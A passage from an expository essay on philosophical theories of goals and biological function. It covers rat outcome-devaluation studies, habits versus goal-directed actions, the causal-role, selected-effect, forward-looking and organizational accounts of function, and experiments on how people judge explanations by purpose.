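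Dretske's account avoids the reverse causation that worried Nissen in *Wright on Teleological Descriptions of Goal-Directed Behavior* by appealing to what C indicated during training. But if the experimenter changes the apparatus so that the light is no longer related to food, C will still cause presses until new experience weakens the connection.

### A rat with no history

Berent Enç and Fred Adams considered a more general worry in "Functions and Goal Directedness" (1992). Suppose a freak accident produces a second rat, identical to the trained one in every detail of its brain and body. It presses the lever when the light comes on, by the same nerves and muscles. If having a goal depends on history, only the trained rat has one, yet this difference has no effect on what either rat does next. It is hard to see, then, how having a goal could explain anything.

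Enç and Adams argued that the same puzzle arises for functions, and that neither accounts that look to the past nor accounts that look to an item's present contribution can easily solve it. Their solution was to deny that goals and functions work through any special causal mechanism. On their view, explanations that cite goals or functions matter because they classify the behaviour to be explained differently. A physiologist can explain why the rat's paw went down, while citing the goal explains why the rat was *getting food*, a category that also includes pulling a chain or running a maze.

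This is close to what Taylor told Noble, that a pattern in behaviour may not show up in a list of the brain states behind it. It is a modest defence of goals, since it gives up the idea that having a goal is an additional cause of the paw's movement. Two trained rats may both have learned to press for food, but classifying their presses as food-getting does not tell us whether food still matters to either of them.

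### Spoiling the food

Psychologists asked whether learned behaviour has goals because they had rival theories of learning. According to an old theory, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response and then plays no further part. A rat trained with food to press a lever presses because it sees the lever, without expecting food. According to a rival theory, the rat has learned that pressing produces food and presses because it wants some. Both theories predict that the rat will press in ordinary training.

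Outcome devaluation separates them. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the usual procedure with rodents:

1. The animals learn to press a lever for a particular food.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes that food undesirable to some of them, either by letting them eat their fill of it or by making them ill after they eat it. The others undergo the same treatment with a different food.
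3. All the animals have access to the lever again, but pressing it produces nothing.

The last step matters because, if pressing still delivered the spoiled food, the rat could learn from each unpleasant pellet to stop pressing. When no food arrives, a rat that presses less than the others must be relying on what it already knew about the lever and the food.

In two experiments reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food regardless of what they did. The rats received the two foods on separate days in the first experiment and alternately within each session in the second. Adams and Dickinson then paired one of the foods with illness, so that the experimental group learned to dislike the food it had worked for and the control group learned to dislike the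 free food. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports that the earned food was sugar pellets and that an injection of lithium chloride caused the illness.

In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less in the test without food. Since the control group had also learned to dislike a food, a general effect of illness cannot easily explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson then let the rats earn food again and confirmed that the two groups' aversions were similarly strong.

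Pressing had never made any of these rats ill, and it had brought both groups food they liked at the time. Their histories of reinforcement for pressing were therefore alike, but they now behaved differently. This is strong evidence against the theory that the reward plays no further part after training. The rats behaved as if they had learned separately that pressing produces the pellets and that the pellets are nasty, and had then combined the two.

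### What a rat has to taste again

Later experiments complicated this picture. In 1991 Balleine and Dickinson made thirsty rats ill once after a session of pressing a lever for sugar solution. In a later test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted the solution again since the illness. It seems a rat may have to discover that it now dislikes a reward before it stops working for it. But the psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats made a response less often after a single illness, even without tasting the food again.

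Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the response was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or, for half the rats, to do the same actions in the opposite order. The rats worked for water in 15 sessions and then for sugar solution in one. Eight received lithium chloride immediately after the sugar session and eight received it six hours later, a delay that had not changed the sugar's value in earlier work. The two groups had performed the second action at almost the same rate during the sugar session, 6.9 and 6.5 times a minute.

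The next day, with no reward given, the rats that had immediately fallen ill performed the second action significantly less than the others. The groups did not differ on the first action. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and half then tasted the sugar again while the rest drank water. Tasting the sugar again reduced the first action but not the second.

Balleine and colleagues took this to mean that two processes are at work. An action just before the reward depends partly on the kind of learning Pavlov studied, in which cues connected with food lose their influence when the food loses its value. An earlier action depends on how the animal has experienced the reward. If they are right, a drop in responding after devaluation is not always evidence that the animal is acting on knowledge of what its response achieves. The drop is more persuasive evidence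 for actions further from the food.

The experiment also shows why the test must leave out the reward. When Balleine and colleagues reintroduced the sugar, the rats in the immediate group soon performed both actions less often, including the one on which the groups had not differed in the test without reward.

### Goal-directed actions and habits

Psychologists in this tradition now commonly require a goal-directed action to be sensitive both to whether it produces the outcome and to the outcome's current value. Dickinson and his colleague Sanne de Wit have called these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Together they are close to the position Ringen had reached by 1985.

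An experimenter can test the belief criterion by reducing how much an action raises the probability of food, a procedure psychologists call contingency degradation. Suppose a rat receives a pellet in half of the minutes in which it presses and in none of the minutes in which it does not. Pressing then raises the probability of food by 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. If the experimenter also delivers free pellets in half of the minutes without a press, the difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Food still follows pressing as often as before, but pressing no longer makes food more likely. A rat that is sensitive to the effect of its action should press less.

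Outcome devaluation tests the desire criterion. A response is a habit if it persists when its outcome has lost its value, or when responding no longer makes the outcome more likely. In a habit, the sight of the lever triggers pressing regardless of what pressing would achieve.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) uses the words differently. It counts a reward as the goal of an action if the animal can perform an arbitrary action to obtain it. Pressing a lever for food qualifies because levers play no part in how rats naturally feed, while swimming up a chemical gradient towards food does not, because the response is fixed. This usage separates learned from built-in responses, but it does not distinguish a rat that still wants the pellets from one that presses out of habit.

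### A habit with the right history

Suppose two rats learn to press the same lever for the same pellets, and the pellets then make both of them ill. After tasting the pellets again, one rat almost stops pressing and the other carries on as before. By the psychologists' criteria, the second rat's pressing is a habit and is not directed at food.

Yet it appears to have the history that Wright requires. Pressing tends to produce pellets, and the rat presses because its earlier presses produced them. On the historical reading of his conditions, food is therefore the goal of both rats, including the one that leaves the pellets in the tray.

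A defender of Wright can point out that devaluation does not change what pressing brings about. It changes only whether the rat wants the result, and neither of Wright's conditions mentions wanting. Contingency degradation is a fairer test of his analysis because it removes the tendency of pressing to bring about the result. This is true, but it helps the defender only a little, because a rat that keeps pressing when pressing makes no difference still satisfies the historical reading and, like a torpedo with a jammed rudder, fails the present-day one.

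One could also say that getting food is the *function* of the habit and not its goal. Wright had already separated the two in his plankton example, and it seems natural to say that the habit of pressing is there because it got the rat food, even if the rat has stopped caring about food. But the habit also meets Wright's conditions for goals, so he would need a further condition to exclude it.

In his 2013 epilogue, Wright required that a result be good for something and that its being good help explain the behaviour. For the rat that stops, pressing depended on whether the pellets were worth having, but for the rat that carries on it did not, or no longer does. The revised account can therefore agree with the psychologists. But learning history no longer settles whether behaviour is goal-directed, because two animals whose responses brought the same rewards can differ in whether the value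 of the result controls what they do now.

There is also some reason to doubt that a habit that fails the test has no goal. A commuter turns left at a junction every weekday without thinking. One Saturday she sets out for the shops, which are to the right, and turns left by mistake. That turn was not a way of getting to the shops, but her equally automatic turn on Monday was surely made in order to get to work. The mistake shows that her habit can continue when it no longer serves its purpose, but it doesn't show that the habit never had one.

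This reply works well for the commuter because her habit serves a wider plan, getting to work, and she would take another road if the usual one were closed. It is less convincing for a rat that presses merely because it sees a lever. If nothing else the rat does depends on getting the pellets, the habit serves no wider plan.

### Does practice turn actions into habits?

According to the standard view, a behaviour begins as a goal-directed action and becomes a habit with practice. After moderate training, animals press a lever less for a food that has been spoiled, but after extensive training they press about as much as they did before it was spoiled. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes this finding as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans, though other results suggest that this overstates how well it replicates.

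Some experiments with mice fit the standard view. In *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* (2021), mice pressed the lever for the devalued reward less after short training, but not after extended training. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (2026) reports that mice with limited training pressed less after 45 minutes of access to the flavour they had worked for than after access to a different flavour.

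Rats have shown the expected shift from goal-directed behaviour to habit less reliably. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats ignored devaluation after two or eight training sessions but responded to it after 16, so their pressing looked like a habit before it looked goal-directed. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions, though some became more sensitive to it over time and others less.

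How often pressing the lever produces a reward may matter as well as how long training lasts. *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices* (2025) compared extensively trained rats on schedules in which a reward became available after an average of 15 or 90 seconds. Only the rats on the 90-second schedule remained sensitive to devaluation. The 15-second group had also received more rewards in total, so this comparison alone cannot show whether the rate or the total was responsible.

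The evidence from people is weaker still. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) reports five failures to induce habits in the laboratory, including attempts to repeat what was then the only successful study of overtraining in healthy adults. In the original study, participants pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos, some for one session and others for six sessions over three days. They then ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it, after which they could press the keys again. Three preregistered experiments in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) used the other criterion. When pressing a key began to make a reward less likely, people with three days of extra training reduced their pressing as much as people with less training.

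A few laboratory sessions may be too little, or too artificial, to create a habit. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reported habits in people who could play a smartphone game whenever they liked. Players landed a spaceship and searched for gold, which was worth real money, and found some on about one visit in three. The warehouse for the gold filled up on the third day for one group and on the tenth day for two others, after which visits cost a little and gained nothing.

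Even a positive result needs careful interpretation, because experimenters infer a habit when devaluing the food does not change behaviour. People who still want some of the food have a reason to keep working for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, argue that weak devaluation can therefore make goal-directed actions look like habits. Adams and Dickinson had checked the strength of their rats' aversions, but the usefulness of that check depends on how well it measured how much the rats still wanted the food.

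Different tests for habit can also give conflicting results. *Does time pressure reveal habits?* (2026) compared devaluation with a task in which people practise responses to cues and then have to give new responses to the same cues. Mistakenly giving an old response under time pressure suggests a habit. The two methods' results diverged, but they came from separate groups of people, and the study had no group with minimal practice for comparison.

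The distinction between actions and habits does not depend on the claim about overtraining. Adams and Dickinson's experiments with rats showed that learned behaviour can depend on the current value of its outcome, whatever effect longer training has. But the amount of training is a poor guide to whether a particular animal's behaviour still depends on that value. To find out, an experimenter has to change the outcome's value and watch what the animal does.

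## Theories of function after Wright, 1975 to 2026

An experimenter can test whether a rat still wants its pellets, but this kind of test cannot show what the rat's heart is for, because a heart has no wants. Philosophers after Wright explained a heart's function by what hearts do now, what they did for earlier animals, or what they are likely to do in future. Among other things, this choice determines whether a heart that cannot pump still has a function.

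### Capacities instead of origins

Hempel, Nagel and Wright all assumed that citing a part's function explains why the part is there. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, accepted this only for artefacts. The upright pointer of a sundial is there because someone wanted its shadow to show the time. But suppose the pointer is a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic, and local people have told the time by it for centuries. Its function is now to show the time, yet this doesn't explain how it got there. Cummins concluded that a function explains a thing's presence only if someone put it there for a reason. Since nobody put hearts in animals, on his view the heart's function doesn't explain why animals have hearts.

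Cummins argued that natural selection, unlike a designer, does not make a trait's function explain its presence. Single-celled freshwater protozoans constantly take in water and would burst without a contractile vacuole, a structure that expels the excess. Marine protozoans also have contractile vacuoles, although they tend to lose water. Cummins thought the vacuole's presence almost certainly had the same explanation in both groups, so what the vacuole does could not be that explanation. In his view, a protozoan has a vacuole because its inherited genetic plan specifies one. Mutations change such plans regardless of usefulness, and selection only removes organisms with bad plans. What the vacuole does can therefore explain why protozoans of this kind still exist, but not why they have vacuoles.

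Marine protozoans might have inherited the vacuole from ancestors that needed it, which weakens the marine example. The argument about mutation is better, but it leaves out structures that take several mutations to build. Suppose a complete vacuole requires two mutations, and each occurs in one cell in a million per generation. If only one cell has the first mutation, the second will almost certainly not occur in it. If the first has spread to ten million cells because it helps them expel water, about ten of them will acquire the second in every generation. The early version's effect of expelling water therefore helps to explain how later cells got the complete vacuole.

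Philosophers still disagree about how much selection explains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some, including Karen Neander, give it a "creative" role, while Elliott Sober treats it as a filter on variations that arise independently. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* argues, against Cummins, that an evolved structure's function can be part of the causal explanation of why the structure is present.

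### The heart on Cummins's analysis

Cummins held that functions explain what a whole system can do. An assembly line can build a car because its workers and machines can each do something simpler, such as fitting a door, and the line puts these tasks in the right order. The function of each worker or machine is the task that helps explain how the line builds cars.

His definition makes functions relative to an explanation of this kind. The function of *x* in a system *s* is to do F, relative to an analysis of how *s* is able to do G, if and only if:

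1. *x* is capable of doing F in *s*, and
2. the analysis adequately explains how *s* can do G, partly by citing *x*'s capacity to do F.

Philosophers call this a causal-role function. For the heart, *s* is the circulatory system and G is carrying oxygen, food and wastes around the body. The heart pumps blood, which takes up oxygen in the lungs and carries it through the vessels to the tissues. Pumping is the heart's function relative to this analysis. Biologists can then explain how the heart pumps by citing its chambers and valves, and can analyse the capacities of those parts in the same way until the remaining capacities follow from general physical and chemical laws.

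The circulatory system can also make a throbbing noise, which the heart's beating explains. To avoid counting this as a function of the heart, Cummins argued that an analysis is more worthwhile when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole system's, when they are different in kind, and when the parts' organisation explains much of what the system does. Explaining the noise by the heart's beating does badly on all three criteria. He admitted that these criteria distinguish analyses only by degree.

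This account fits some cases that are difficult for rival accounts. Nagel had tied functions to what an organism needs, but people can manage without their left kidney if the right one works, and the left kidney still has the function of removing waste. Cummins also imagined that flying had stopped helping pigeons to survive, perhaps because they had plenty of food and no predators. We would still say that their wings were for flying, and anatomists would still want to know how the wings made flight possible.

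The drawback of Cummins's analysis is that it leaves no room for malfunction. A heart too damaged to pump, like the one with a hole in its septum, has no capacity to pump, so on this analysis pumping is not its function. Cummins made an exception for things that someone intended to do a job they cannot do, but the exception does not cover hearts, because no one designed them.

Godfrey-Smith thinks that Cummins's approach can allow for malfunction after all. He suggests that a heart malfunctions if it cannot do what other hearts do that explains how blood circulates. But this assumes that we already know why the defective organ belongs with the others. Millikan pressed this question in *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989). Resemblance is not enough, because a piece of driftwood can look like an oar without being one. Things can also have a function that they usually fail to perform. Most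 mating displays, for example, could fail to attract a mate and still have that function.

Millikan also pointed out that under Cummins's definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain in an explanation of how the soil stays moist. She accepted that clouds *function as* rain-makers in the water cycle, but denied that they have a purpose.

### Functions as selected effects

Millikan developed her own theory in a 1984 book, and Neander developed a similar one in a 1983 thesis and later papers. Both hold that a trait's function is a selected effect, meaning an effect for which past selection favoured the trait. Millikan's version excludes pebbles and broken hoses by requiring that an item with a function come from a line of copies. In a formulation that Buller quotes, Neander says that an item's function is to do what items of its type did that helped an organism's ancestors pass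 on their genes and caused selection to favour the genes responsible for the item.

Some biologists think that zebras' stripes spread because they deter biting flies. If this is right, deterring flies is a function of the stripes, while entertaining people on safari is an accidental benefit. As Garson argues in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017), citing this function helps explain why zebras have stripes. Like the deaf cat's ears, stripes that fail to deter flies still have their function by descent, which answers Millikan's question about what groups defective items with working ones.

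William Harvey's case seems to be a problem for definitions of function that mention natural selection, because he knew what the heart was for without knowing anything about selection. If "function" *means* "selected effect", it is hard to see how he could have understood his own discovery. Wright, Boorse and Nagel all used this kind of argument against such definitions.

Millikan replied that she was not trying to describe what people have in mind when they use the word "function". She compared her definition to the discovery that gold is the element with atomic number 79. People recognised gold by its colour and weight long before anyone knew its atomic number, and the definition identifies what they had been recognising. In the same way, Harvey could identify functions by their outward signs without knowing what made them functions.

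Neander disagreed with this defence. In *Functions as Selected Effects* (1991), she argued that it was wrong to reject conceptual analysis, the attempt to work out what a concept involves. She thought the relevant concept is the one present-day biologists use, so Harvey's ignorance of Darwin doesn't count against an analysis of it.

Millikan's reply has the advantage that Harvey and modern biologists can be talking about the same thing when they say that hearts are for pumping. Neander's reply makes it less clear how much their claims have in common. But Millikan's comparison with gold works only if the things we call functions share a single underlying nature, and her critics dispute that they do.

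### Feathers and recent selection

A trait can spread for one reason and remain for another. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a possible history in which feathers first spread because they helped birds' ancestors attract mates, later helped them keep warm, and later still became more common because they helped with flight. In 1982 Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word "exaptation" for changes of this kind. A theory that defines a trait's function by why the trait first spread would imply that the function of today's flight feathers is to attract mates, even in birds whose feathers no longer do so.

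Godfrey-Smith and Paul Griffiths each proposed that only recent selection matters to a trait's function. In Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" version, a trait's functions are the effects that have recently led selection to maintain it. A wing feather's function can then be flight, whatever feathers were originally for. This version also fits the distinction many biologists draw between explaining how a trait evolved and explaining its function, since a trait's first appearance and its recent maintenance can have different causes.

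Griffiths tried to specify how recent the selection must be by referring to the last evolutionarily significant period for the trait, which is still rather vague. A further problem is that selection favours a trait over alternatives. If no birds with worse flight feathers have hatched recently, selection has had nothing to remove, so it is doubtful that recent selection has maintained the feathers, even though they may be as useful as ever. A defender could count the selection that would have occurred if worse feathers had appeared, but then the function no longer depends only on what actually happened.

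### A double with no past

Suppose that scattered molecules happen to come together and form an exact copy of you. The copy's heart pumps blood, but it has no ancestors and was not produced by selection. Millikan accepted that, on her theory, pumping blood is not the heart's function. Her theory also implies that the copy's eyes are not for seeing, and that when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no purpose.

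Many people find it hard to believe that a copy without the right history has no functions. They object that the theory gives the wrong answer, which is a different problem from the puzzle about Enç and Adams's duplicate rat. Millikan compared the copy to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't. She argued that in the real world nothing nearly as complex as a human body exists without the right history, so complex organisation is a reliable sign of function but isn't what function consists in.

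This reply defends the theory as an account of real organisms, but the oddity remains. If one of the copy's heart valves began to leak, a surgeon would have the same reason to repair it as in any other patient. Millikan can rightly say that the surgeon needs to know only what keeps the patient alive, not what the valve is for, but this suggests that doctors can do much of their work without her notion of function.

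### New functions within a lifetime

An antibody that has never existed before can protect someone against a new infection. Evolution cannot have selected this particular antibody, so the theory has to explain how it can have a function.

Millikan relied on what she called derived functions. The immune system has the function of protecting the body, which it normally does by making suitable antibodies. A new antibody gets its function from the system that made it, even if no earlier antibody was like it. The same idea applies to the first windscreen washer button. On Millikan's theory, the engineer's intention has the function of bringing about what the engineer intends, and the button gets its function from that intention. The button can therefore have a function even if it has never worked.

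Garson accepts that there are derived functions, but thinks they explain some new functions in a needlessly roundabout way. Trial-and-error learning already looks like a process of selection, as Skinner noticed. Millikan counted it as copying, with each of a rat's lever presses a copy of earlier ones. Garson suspects it is more accurate to say that the rat keeps one disposition and loses others, without anything copying itself.

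Garson's generalized theory drops the requirement of copying. On this theory, a trait's function is the activity that led it to reproduce more, or simply to last longer ("differential retention"), than its rivals in a population. Garson argues that retention explains why a trait is there just as well as reproduction does, and allows equally well for accidents and malfunctions. Anyone who accepts the selected effects theory for these reasons should therefore accept his broader version.

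### Competition in a kitten's brain

Garson's main example is synapses, the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals. Synapses don't reproduce, but they can compete to stay connected to the same cell.

Many cells in a cat's visual cortex normally respond to both eyes. In experiments published in 1963, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived newborn kittens of sight in one eye. Over the next few months, most of these cells came to respond only to the open eye, even after the other eye could see again. Kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept cells that responded to both, so disuse alone cannot explain the change. Wiesel and Hubel concluded that the two eyes' connections had been competing.

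Suppose two synapses connect to one of these cells, one carrying signals from the open eye and the other from the covered eye. The first is more active, and its activity helps eliminate the second, leaving the cell connected only to the open eye. On Garson's account, the surviving synapse is there because it carried visual information, so carrying visual information is its function. If it later stops transmitting signals properly, it malfunctions.

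Lasting longer is not enough for a function, however. Hard rocks on a beach survive the waves longer than soft ones, but hardness isn't a function of rocks. Garson therefore requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. The kitten's synapses meet this requirement because the survival of one makes the other's less likely. Rocks on a beach normally don't, since each survives or wears away regardless of the others. Garson gives the same reply to Bedau's crystals, which he thinks don't affect one another's chances either.

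Neander suggested a harder case to Garson, in which the rocks lie in a pile and the waves rub them together. The hard rocks now help to wear down the soft ones, so the rocks do affect one another's chances. Garson responds with the philosopher John Matthewson's idea that each member of a proper population interacts with many others, not just a few neighbours. This requirement would exclude the pile of rocks, but it might also exclude the synapses if only a handful compete for each cell. If Garson relaxes it when groups are small, a small pile in which every rock rubs against every other seems to qualify.

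Bourrat (2021) was among the critics who continued to object that the generalized theory gives functions to things that do not seem to have them. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, answered several critics of his appeal to populations and defined a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, instead defended the resources of Millikan's original theory.

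### Looking to the future

John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter thought that all these theories were wrong to define functions by looking to the past. In *Functions* (1987), they proposed that a trait has a function if it gives an organism a propensity that makes survival more likely in the organism's natural habitat. Most bees never use their stings, but a sting still improves a bee's prospects, much as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking.

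Bigelow and Pargetter modelled this proposal on biological fitness. Biologists treat fitness as a disposition that exists before anyone knows which animals will survive. If "the fittest" just meant "those that survived", explaining survival by fitness would be empty. Bigelow and Pargetter argued that functions should work the same way. If having a function consists in having contributed to survival in the past, a trait's function cannot explain its past success. On their theory, a useful mutation has a function in the first animal that carries it, and it may spread *because* it has that function.

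*Rethinking Functions* (2024) similarly reverses the order of explanation. On its account, functions are regular contributions to an organism's biological goals, and selection can favour an effect because the effect is a function. A supporter of the selected-effects theory can reply that the mutation spread because of what it did, and that the explanation loses nothing if we call this its function only later.

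A forward-looking theory can easily account for the accidental double, because its heart improves its chances of survival as much as yours does. Bigelow and Pargetter also imagined a world exactly like ours that had come into existence by chance five minutes ago. They thought teeth in that world would still be for pulping food.

The sound of the heart is a harder case, because the theory appears to count alerting doctors as a function. Bigelow and Pargetter suggested that the sound does not count because it is an unavoidable by-product of pumping. They acknowledged that their theory might need to be formulated more carefully to exclude such cases.

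Malfunction is also difficult for Bigelow and Pargetter's account. They can say that a healthy heart keeps its function when the lungs fail, because it would help the animal survive if the lungs were healthy. But a heart too diseased to pump does not improve the animal's chances of survival. We could appeal to what hearts of its kind normally do, but this brings back Millikan's question of what puts a defective heart in the same kind as healthy ones.

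Millikan also argued that accounts of this sort tacitly depend on history. To say what helps a mouse survive in normal conditions, we need to know which conditions are normal. They cannot just be the conditions in which most mice now live. If someone threw every mouse but one into outer space, outer space would not become the normal environment for the mouse left behind. Bigelow and Pargetter allow for this by saying that, after a sudden change, an animal's "natural habitat" at first still means its old one. This answer is sensible, but it makes their theory depend partly on the past as well.

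### Parts that help to keep themselves going

The organizational theory of function starts from the fact that organisms maintain themselves. In the version that Matteo Mossio and colleagues published in 2009, a part has a function if what it does helps to maintain a complex, organised system, and the system in turn maintains the part. The Stanford Encyclopedia again gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and so supplies oxygen and nutrients to the whole body, including the heart's own cells.

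This revives the idea that an effect can help keep its own cause in existence, which Wright's critics had challenged with examples of sticks and pebbles in streams. The requirement of complex organisation is meant to exclude those cases, since a stick and its backwash do not form a system of different parts that maintain one another. The theory does not require a history of selection, so an accidental double's heart could acquire a function as soon as it began to keep the double alive. Its supporters also claim that it combines the advantages of backward-looking and forward-looking theories, because it describes how a part persists through a continuing process.

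Reproduction is the difficult case for the theory. Some salmon die after breeding, so their reproductive organs help to destroy the system that maintains them. Milk and sperm contribute to an offspring rather than to the body that made them. The theory can assign functions to such things only if it treats the system as continuing across generations.

Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argued in 2016 that this makes the organizational theory etiological after all. If the system includes both parents and offspring, a salmon's reproductive organs are there because similar organs in its parents produced offspring, an explanation with the same structure as Wright's formula. The argument undermines the claim that the theory offers an alternative to explaining functions by their history, though it does not show that the theory is false. An organizational theorist could still reply that this kind of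 history need not involve selection among competitors.

### When success depends on how many others do it

Supporters of the selected effects theory often argue that only their theory lets a trait's function explain why the trait exists. In *Are biological traits explained by their 'selected effect' functions?*, Christie, Brusse and colleagues (2022) deny that selected effect functions generally explain this. Griffiths, who had proposed one of the standard definitions of such functions, co-wrote the paper.

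Their objection concerns frequency-dependent selection, in which a trait's usefulness depends on how common it is. Imagine gulls that inherit a habit of either catching fish or stealing them from other gulls. A gull that catches its own fish raises two chicks on average. Stealing works well when thieves are rare but badly when there are few fishers left to rob, so suppose that a thief raises 5 − 10*p* chicks, where *p* is the proportion of thieves. If 10 per cent of the gulls steal, each thief raises four chicks and stealing spreads. If 40 per cent steal, each thief raises only one and stealing declines. The two habits do equally well when 5 − 10*p* = 2, so the population settles at 30 per cent thieves.

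On the selected-effects theory, the function of stealing is presumably to get food, because this is how stealing helped earlier thieves. But thieves also get food when 40 per cent of the gulls steal, and at that frequency stealing becomes less common. The function therefore doesn't explain why stealing spread to 30 per cent of the gulls and no further. Christie and colleagues argue that selected-effects theories identify when a trait made its bearers fitter than their rivals, and wrongly count this as an explanation of why the trait evolved. Environments that vary for other reasons raise a similar problem, and Christie and colleagues consider both kinds of variation ubiquitous in evolution.

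According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Okasha replied that the problem may be less serious if evolution usually leads to a stable equilibrium. The gulls have such an equilibrium. If the proportion of thieves falls to 20 per cent, each thief raises three chicks and stealing becomes more common again. The food that thieves get therefore helps to explain why stealing does not die out, but not why other gulls continue to fish.

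Garson replied that Christie and colleagues had misidentified what functions are supposed to explain. Philosophers have asked for some two thousand years how a thing's effects can have anything to do with why it is there. In his view, answering that question often requires citing a recent or partial contribution to fitness, even if the full story is more complicated. Justine Kingsbury similarly argues that the critics mischaracterise the theory's aims and assumptions.

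These replies seem adequate if the question is why there are any thieving gulls at all. But the supply of gulls to rob is just as necessary to the explanation as the food that thieves get, and nobody calls that supply the function of stealing. *Pressing Christie, Brusse, et al.'s Objection* asks what justifies singling out selected effects from the other factors that explain how common a trait is, and finds no satisfactory general answer for cases where selection varies in this way.

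The dispute matters beyond biology because some philosophers use selected effects to distinguish health from disease, or to say what a thought represents. Christie and colleagues argue that the theory can support such uses only if it explains why traits exist. They add that its assumptions are least likely to hold for the evolution of representation, where many of its supporters most want to use it.

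### Keeping more than one concept

Millikan never claimed that her definition captured every use of the word "function", and she called Cummins's notion "highly illuminating". Godfrey-Smith likewise recommends keeping both notions and not confusing them. His example is myelin, the fatty covering around some nerve fibres, which lets signals travel efficiently over long distances. A biologist who calls this myelin's function may be explaining why animals have it or how a brain does complicated things. Evidence about selection is relevant to the first explanation, while the second requires an analysis of how the brain works.

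Philip Kitcher tried to unite the two concepts through the idea of design, which he traced to human intention and natural selection. On his view, a part has a function if it helps a designed system meet the demands on it, even if nobody intended that contribution and selection did not favour it.

Godfrey-Smith replied with an example from the biologist Richard Levins. Fruit flies develop faster in the heat and end up smaller, apparently as an unavoidable result of their chemistry. Small flies dry out more easily, so it is better to be large in dry places. For one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid, so the flies tend to be larger in the dry places, where they need to be. Around Puerto Rico the hot places are dry, and the same chemistry makes the flies small where this is dangerous. Kitcher's view seems to imply that the Middle Eastern flies' chemistry has the function of adjusting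 their size to the humidity. Godfrey-Smith thinks these flies are merely lucky. One can still explain how they cope with dry places by citing their chemistry, as Cummins would, without suggesting that they have this chemistry because it helps them cope.

People who accept both concepts disagree about where each belongs. Selected effects could belong to evolutionary biology, and causal roles to fields such as physiology and neuroscience. Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, rejects this division and argues that a single discipline can use several concepts of function. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, goes further and denies that physiologists use Cummins's original notion to explain how bodies and brains operate. She thinks their explanations use both a minimal notion of function and a notion of normal function, which could be a selected effect.

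Garson's and Neander's view fits medicine better than a strict division between disciplines. A kidney specialist needs to know how the organ's parts filter blood, which calls for an analysis of capacities. She also needs to be able to say that a patient's kidney is failing to do what it is for, and Cummins's definition alone is not enough for that.

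## Experiments on when people accept explanations by purpose

Wright wanted to say what we ordinarily mean when we say that something is there in order to do something, so it counts against his analysis if people reject such explanations in cases that meet his conditions, or accept them in cases that don't. Psychologists have collected many judgements about such explanations. These judgements show which explanations people find acceptable, not which are true, since someone can understand "in order to" and still accept a false explanation about rocks. If functions are like gold, as Millikan argued, people's judgements also can't show what functions are.

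### Sally's caves

Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, tested Wright's condition directly. They gave 36 Harvard undergraduates three short stories each. One concerned Sally, who owns a canyon park where tourists picnic in the caves. The tourists like large caves, because these produce echoes, and by the end all of Sally's caves are large. There were three versions of how this happened:

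- **Design:** Sally enlarges the caves so that they will produce louder echoes.
- **Popularity:** Sally doesn't know why tourists prefer large caves, but she notices that they do and enlarges the rest.
- **Accident:** Sally enlarges the caves by mistake while making them safer.

The students then had to say why Sally's caves are large. They could accept any number of the suggested answers, and they rated how satisfying each accepted answer was from 1 to 7. The key answer was "Because larger caves produce audible echoes." Wright's condition holds in the design and popularity versions, since Sally would not have enlarged the caves if large ones did not echo. It fails in the accident version, where the echoes are welcome but are not part of why the caves are large.

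Across all the stories, 86 per cent accepted the explanation by purpose in the design version, 50 per cent in the popularity version and 17 per cent in the accident version. Those who accepted it found it more satisfying in the design version (average rating 5.8) than in the popularity version (4.2). Nearly everyone accepted the plain causal answer, that Sally had enlarged the caves, in every version.

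Other stories were about artefacts, such as satellite dishes, or parts of animals, such as cats' ears. The kind of thing a story was about made no significant difference, although a study this small could have missed a modest one. Psychologists had usually described adults as accepting purposes for artefacts and living things but not for rocks. Lombrozo and Carey's results suggest that people care more about how a feature came about than about what kind of thing has it. For example, we explain a teapot's handle by what it is for, but we don't explain an accidental scratch on its spout that way.

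### Why half of the students said no

If Wright's conditions were sufficient, students should have accepted the explanation by purpose as often in the popularity version as in the design version. Some students may not have noticed that the echoes made a difference. Lombrozo and Carey checked this with 32 more students and popularity stories such as one about Fred, a genetic engineer who sells weed-eating gophers. Customers prefer gophers with pointy claws because the claws damage the roots of weeds. Fred knows only that pointy claws sell, so he gives them to all his gophers. The students answered correctly 81 per cent of the time when asked whether Fred would probably have decided otherwise if pointy claws did not damage roots. But they accepted the explanation by purpose only 53 per cent of the time, so many understood the story and still rejected the explanation.

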